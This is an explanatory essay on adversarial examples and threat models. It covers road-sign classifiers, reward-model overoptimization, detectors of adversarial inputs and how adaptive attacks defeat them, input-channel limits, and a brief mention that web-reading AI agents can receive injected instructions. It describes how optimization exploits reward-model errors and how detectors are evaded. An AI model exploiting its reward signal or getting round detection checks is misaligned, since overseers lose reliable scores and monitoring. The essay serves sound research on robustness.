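The maker of the road-sign classifier might say that nobody is attacking it. Security engineers examine such a claim by writing a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that most studies of defenses skipped this step. A typical study gave the attacker a random photograph and allowed only tiny changes to it. The group looked for a real product whose attackers had to make undetectable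 changes, and found no convincing example. Real attackers can often choose their own starting point and make changes that anyone can see. The table lists some of their examples.

| System | Who supplies the input | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | The spammer | The message must still advertise something |
| Malware detector | The malware's author | The program must still do its damage |
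| Copyright filter for live video | The pirate | Viewers must still enjoy the match |
| Face recognition at a guarded entrance | The person entering | The guards must see an ordinary face |
| Face unlock on a stolen phone | The thief | Only what the thief can physically make |

All of these systems attract adversaries because they can keep people from getting something they want. Programs that try to recognize AI-generated pictures do too. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) examined detectors that run a picture through part of an image generator and measure how closely the result matches the original. Small changes to the pictures made the detectors much less accurate, even when the attacker and the detector used different generators. The experiments used few images, and the attacks may not work on other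 kinds of detector.

A program that sorts parts on a factory's own conveyor belt faces no adversary. Dust, lighting and wear determine what its camera sees, so average-case performance is the right measure, and a held-out test estimates it. But this depends on where the program is used. Drexler counted the reuse of well-tested components among the advantages of narrow services, and a reused component may face an adversary in its next product.

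Road signs fall in between. Anyone can reach them, but few people want to cause a crash, and those who do have easier methods than computing a pattern of stickers. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. So the carmaker has little reason to worry about invisible changes to pixels. But the classifier could still be unsafe, even though attackers have easier options than fooling it.

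The carmaker can calculate how common attacks must be before a defense is worthwhile. Suppose the ordinary classifier reads 99 percent of untouched signs correctly and no attacked ones, while a robust classifier reads 93 percent of untouched signs and 70 percent of attacked ones. If a share *q* of signs is under attack, the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes when

0.70 × *q* > 0.06 × (1 − *q*)

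which is true when *q* is above about 8 percent. No town has that many doctored signs. But if a deliberate misreading does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.09 percent.

Some attackers would even prefer the robust classifier. If they can submit as many pictures as they like, they can keep submitting unaltered ones until the classifier makes a mistake. This takes about 100 tries on average with the ordinary classifier and 14 with the robust one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and note that many published defenses make it easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

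### When the adversary is a search

An ordinary search for the best design can act as an adversary, even if nobody wants the system to fail. Suppose an engineer trains a model to predict a wing's drag from its shape, because a prediction takes milliseconds and a proper simulation takes hours. A held-out test confirms that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Suppose also that all the shapes the engineer is considering really have the same drag. The best-looking of 1,000 shapes will still seem about 3.2 percent better than average, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9 percent better, because the search picks the shapes that the model most overrates. If the search follows the model's gradient instead of trying shapes at random, it does essentially the same calculation as an attack on an image classifier.

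Developers of language models face this problem with reward models. A reward model is a network that scores an answer to a question by estimating how much people would like it. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have picked the better one, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as developers push the score higher. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. That model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

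In the simplest experiment, a language model wrote *n* answers to each question and the small reward model picked its favorite. The group measured how far this selection moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones. Their distance, *d*, is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. On average, the true score of the chosen answers followed the curve

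*R* = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

where *R* is the improvement over an unselected answer, and *α* and *β* are positive numbers that depend on the small reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*), and by the formula is back where it started at twice that distance. The group chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also fitted the results for up to 60,000. When they trained the language model on the scores instead of choosing among its answers, the curve was *d* × (*α* − *β* ln *d*), which also rises and then falls.

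One riddle in the study asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten answers to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge," which had a true score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high as the sponge but which had a true score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a true score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

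Random error alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean would then have an expected true score 1 point above the mean. Higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the search leaving the range of answers that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

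Larger reward models and more training data both helped. But Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, at least in a simplified setting where true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* comparisons between answers, no method can improve the average true score by more than

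*σ* × √(2 ln(1 + 2*M*))

This limit is 3.9*σ* for a thousand comparisons and only 5.4*σ* for a million. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak true score rose about as slowly.

Unlike people who run spam filters, developers control this adversary and can stop it. To stop at the right point, they need to know when the true score peaks, so they have to keep asking people to judge some of the answers. They can also use those judgments to train a new reward model as the answers change.

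### Turning strange inputs away

Developers who can't make a classifier label hostile inputs correctly might train it to recognize and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed. Six were much weaker than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. All ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked.

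One of the detectors was a digit-reading network with an eleventh label, "adversarial," which it was trained to give to attacked digits. It caught 98.5 percent of them when the attacker didn't know about the extra label. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the protected network, this time also avoiding the eleventh label. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than before. If the detector is a separate network, an attacker can combine the two networks into a single function with an extra label and attack that.

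The most successful detector switched off random parts of the network, ran each picture through it 30 times, and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it, the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered digits. They then searched for changes that would fool many copies of the network at once, each with different random parts switched off, and this worked 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 photographs the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

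Researchers now commonly test detectors against attackers who know about them, which is much more informative than the older practice of testing against attackers who don't. In *USAD* (2026), the attacker searches for the change that maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detector's measure of suspicion, so a single search works against both. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) and *GraphRectify* (2026) also attack the classifier and detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one kind of attack also did well on four others. The detector had therefore learned more than the quirks of one attack, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets it. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which introduces another detector, warns that detection can remain as hard as correct classification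 when the attacker is fully informed.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a version of this. Suppose that a detector labels a certain photograph correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every picture within a distance *ε* of it. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and that withstands changes half as large:

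1. The attacker changes the photograph by at most *ε*/2 and submits the result.
2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the classifier uses the detector's label, which must be right.
3. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within *ε*/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts. There is at least one, because the original photograph is among them.
4. The picture it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, so the detector's label for it must be right too.

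The search in step 3 would take far too long to run, but the argument helps check published claims. One detector's developers reported results that implied at least 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of length 2.9. If that were true, the slow classifier would be at least 75 percent accurate against changes of length 1.45, where the best known classifier was 30 percent accurate. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied a similar breakthrough, which none of their developers had claimed. Most of these developers had tested only fixed attacks.

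A robust classifier can likewise be turned into a slow detector that handles changes twice as large. Allowing a system to reject pictures therefore roughly doubles the size of the changes it can handle. The proof doesn't extend to stickers, because a sticker's size is usually measured by the number of neighboring pixels it covers, and sizes measured this way don't add together as step 4 requires.

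Rejecting inputs also has drawbacks. If a detector catches every attack but also rejects 1 percent of ordinary pictures, and one picture in a million is an attack, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real attack. The system also has to do something after rejecting an input. A phone can ask for a passcode, but a car approaching an intersection has to stop or keep going, and a Go program that refuses to play from an unfamiliar position loses the game.

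### Closing the channel

A detector is usually another trained model or statistical test, so an attacker can search for inputs that fool it too. Engineers can instead limit which inputs an attacker can send, without judging whether each one is hostile.

Controlling where the data comes from can limit attacks. If the car's camera signs each picture cryptographically, someone who has broken into the car's computer can't replace the picture's 3,072 numbers with their own. They can only use scenes that they can arrange in front of the lens. This rules out most of the pixel-level attacks in the research literature, but it doesn't stop attacks that use stickers, because the camera records the stickers along with the rest of the scene.

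Another way is to accept fewer inputs. An adversary can drive over the traffic light controller's ten road sensors in any pattern, but every pattern produces one of 1,024 readings that the engineers have already checked. The pilot of an intruding aircraft can influence four of the five numbers that an ACAS Xu network receives (all but the drone's own speed), but engineers can prove properties for whole ranges of those numbers. In both cases the adversary can still influence the input but gains nothing by doing so. This is harder to achieve for road signs. If every sign transmitted one of forty digitally signed codes by radio, engineers could test all forty, but the car would no longer need an image classifier. Developers often use a trained model because they can't reduce the input to a short list.

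An operator can also limit how often an attacker can try. Attackers who can't see a model's parameters often submit many slightly different versions of one picture and watch how the answers change. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a defense that looks for such series. Two standard attacks on an ImageNet classifier never succeeded against it. Against an older defense of the same type, one attack succeeded 35 percent of the time and needed an average of about 23,000 queries, and the other succeeded 55 percent of the time and needed about 41,000.

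An attack designed to get around this kind of defense succeeded, but only by adding a lot of noise. According to the study, that defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack, but Gilmer and colleagues' examples suggest otherwise, since spammers and pirates don't need their changes to be invisible. Some attacks also take very few queries. Gilmer and colleagues typically needed only six tries to fool one of the most robust digit classifiers of the time by drawing a line at a random angle across a handwritten digit. An attacker who trains a substitute model at home may not need any practice queries, and limits of this kind can't protect a program like KataGo, which anyone can download.

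### How much harm one wrong answer can do

How much harm a wrong answer does depends mainly on what other people and machines do with it. KataGo loses a game when an opponent exploits its weakness to a ring of stones. A car's stop-sign classifier is also a narrow system, and its task is simpler than playing Go, but someone may die if it misreads a sign.

Adversarial inputs sometimes do very little damage. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a driver who alters a license plate to fool a traffic camera may only cause a person to look at the photograph. Companies that use trained models to detect malware often assume that a determined attacker can fool the models, so they may use them only to catch known types of malware, or to decide which expert should look at a suspicious file first.

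A carmaker can also plan for misread signs. Gilmer and colleagues note that it has to anyway, because wind blows signs over and some intersections are missing signs. Suppose the car also carries a map of stop signs and stops if either the map shows one or the classifier detects one. If the classifier misses one stop sign in 1,000, the map lacks one in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, the car drives through one stop sign in a million. An attacker with stickers can make the classifier fail every time, which raises the chance to one in 1,000 at a random intersection, and to certainty at an intersection where the attacker has found that the map lacks the sign.

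The map is still a good defense because it leaves the attacker far fewer places to attack. But the car now stops whenever the classifier labels something a stop sign, which gives the attacker a new opportunity. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling shirts with street signs printed on them. Someone wearing a stop-sign shirt might be able to halt traffic, which is usually less dangerous than making a car miss a stop sign but much easier to do.

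The harm is harder to limit when one trained component feeds another. Training a planning program on the classifier's normal output exposes it to ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two parking signs in the rain. But an attacker can make the classifier produce a series of confident but wrong readings that may be unlike anything in the planner's training or tests. Testing each component separately, as Drexler recommends, would not reveal this problem unless the testers also fed the planner the worst outputs the classifier can produce.

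A reward model only returns a single number, so it can do almost no harm on its own. But developers use that number to train language models, so a mistake in the reward model can influence every answer those models give.

### General systems and people

A defender of narrow systems may accept all this and reply that general systems are worse. Tseng and colleagues, who failed to make Go programs robust, similarly argue that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. Go is a small, well-defined world in which programs are far better than people and attackers can only make legal moves.

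This argument has some merit. A general AI agent that reads web pages and email has a much larger attack surface than a road-sign classifier, since anyone who can write to it can try to give it instructions. Its developers also have no exact rule for deciding whether it has failed, as the scoring rules provide in Go.

But Go is also unusually hard in some ways. The attackers could practice against a frozen copy of the program for as long as they liked, and the program had to answer every move without help. It had also learned almost entirely from games against itself, which rarely contained rings. A general system learns from much more varied material, which may help. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which image networks became more robust when researchers trained them on more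 pictures or on several tasks at once. In large vision models, though, the gains from more data have been modest. The inference from Go to general systems is therefore plausible but far from proved.

Even if a narrow classifier is safer than a general model that does the same job, it may still fail whenever someone puts the right stickers on a sign. Knowing that it is safer can therefore only help a carmaker choose between the two.

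People are another natural comparison, because the classifier replaces a human driver's eyes. Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether pictures altered to fool networks also affect people. For example, they took a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck and made two versions of it, one altered to make networks see a cat and the other to make them see a truck. Participants could look at both for as long as they liked before choosing the one that looked more like a cat.

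When no color value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the same version as the networks 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With almost 400 participants, this tiny effect was statistically significant, and it grew with larger changes. A network that wasn't among those used to make the pictures agreed with them 85.3 percent of the time. In a separate test, people asked what an altered picture showed made few mistakes, even when color values had changed by up to 16 levels.

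These results fit reasonably well with *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, an earlier study of other kinds of adversarial images. In that study, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for superficial clues such as color. Both studies suggest that pictures designed to fool networks have little effect on people.

However, the comparison favors people, because the researchers computed the changes from the networks' gradients, and nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain. The 52 percent is therefore a lower bound on how far a small change can sway people, just as a trained attacker's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable a Go program is. Camouflage and disguises, developed through centuries of trial and error, fool people too.
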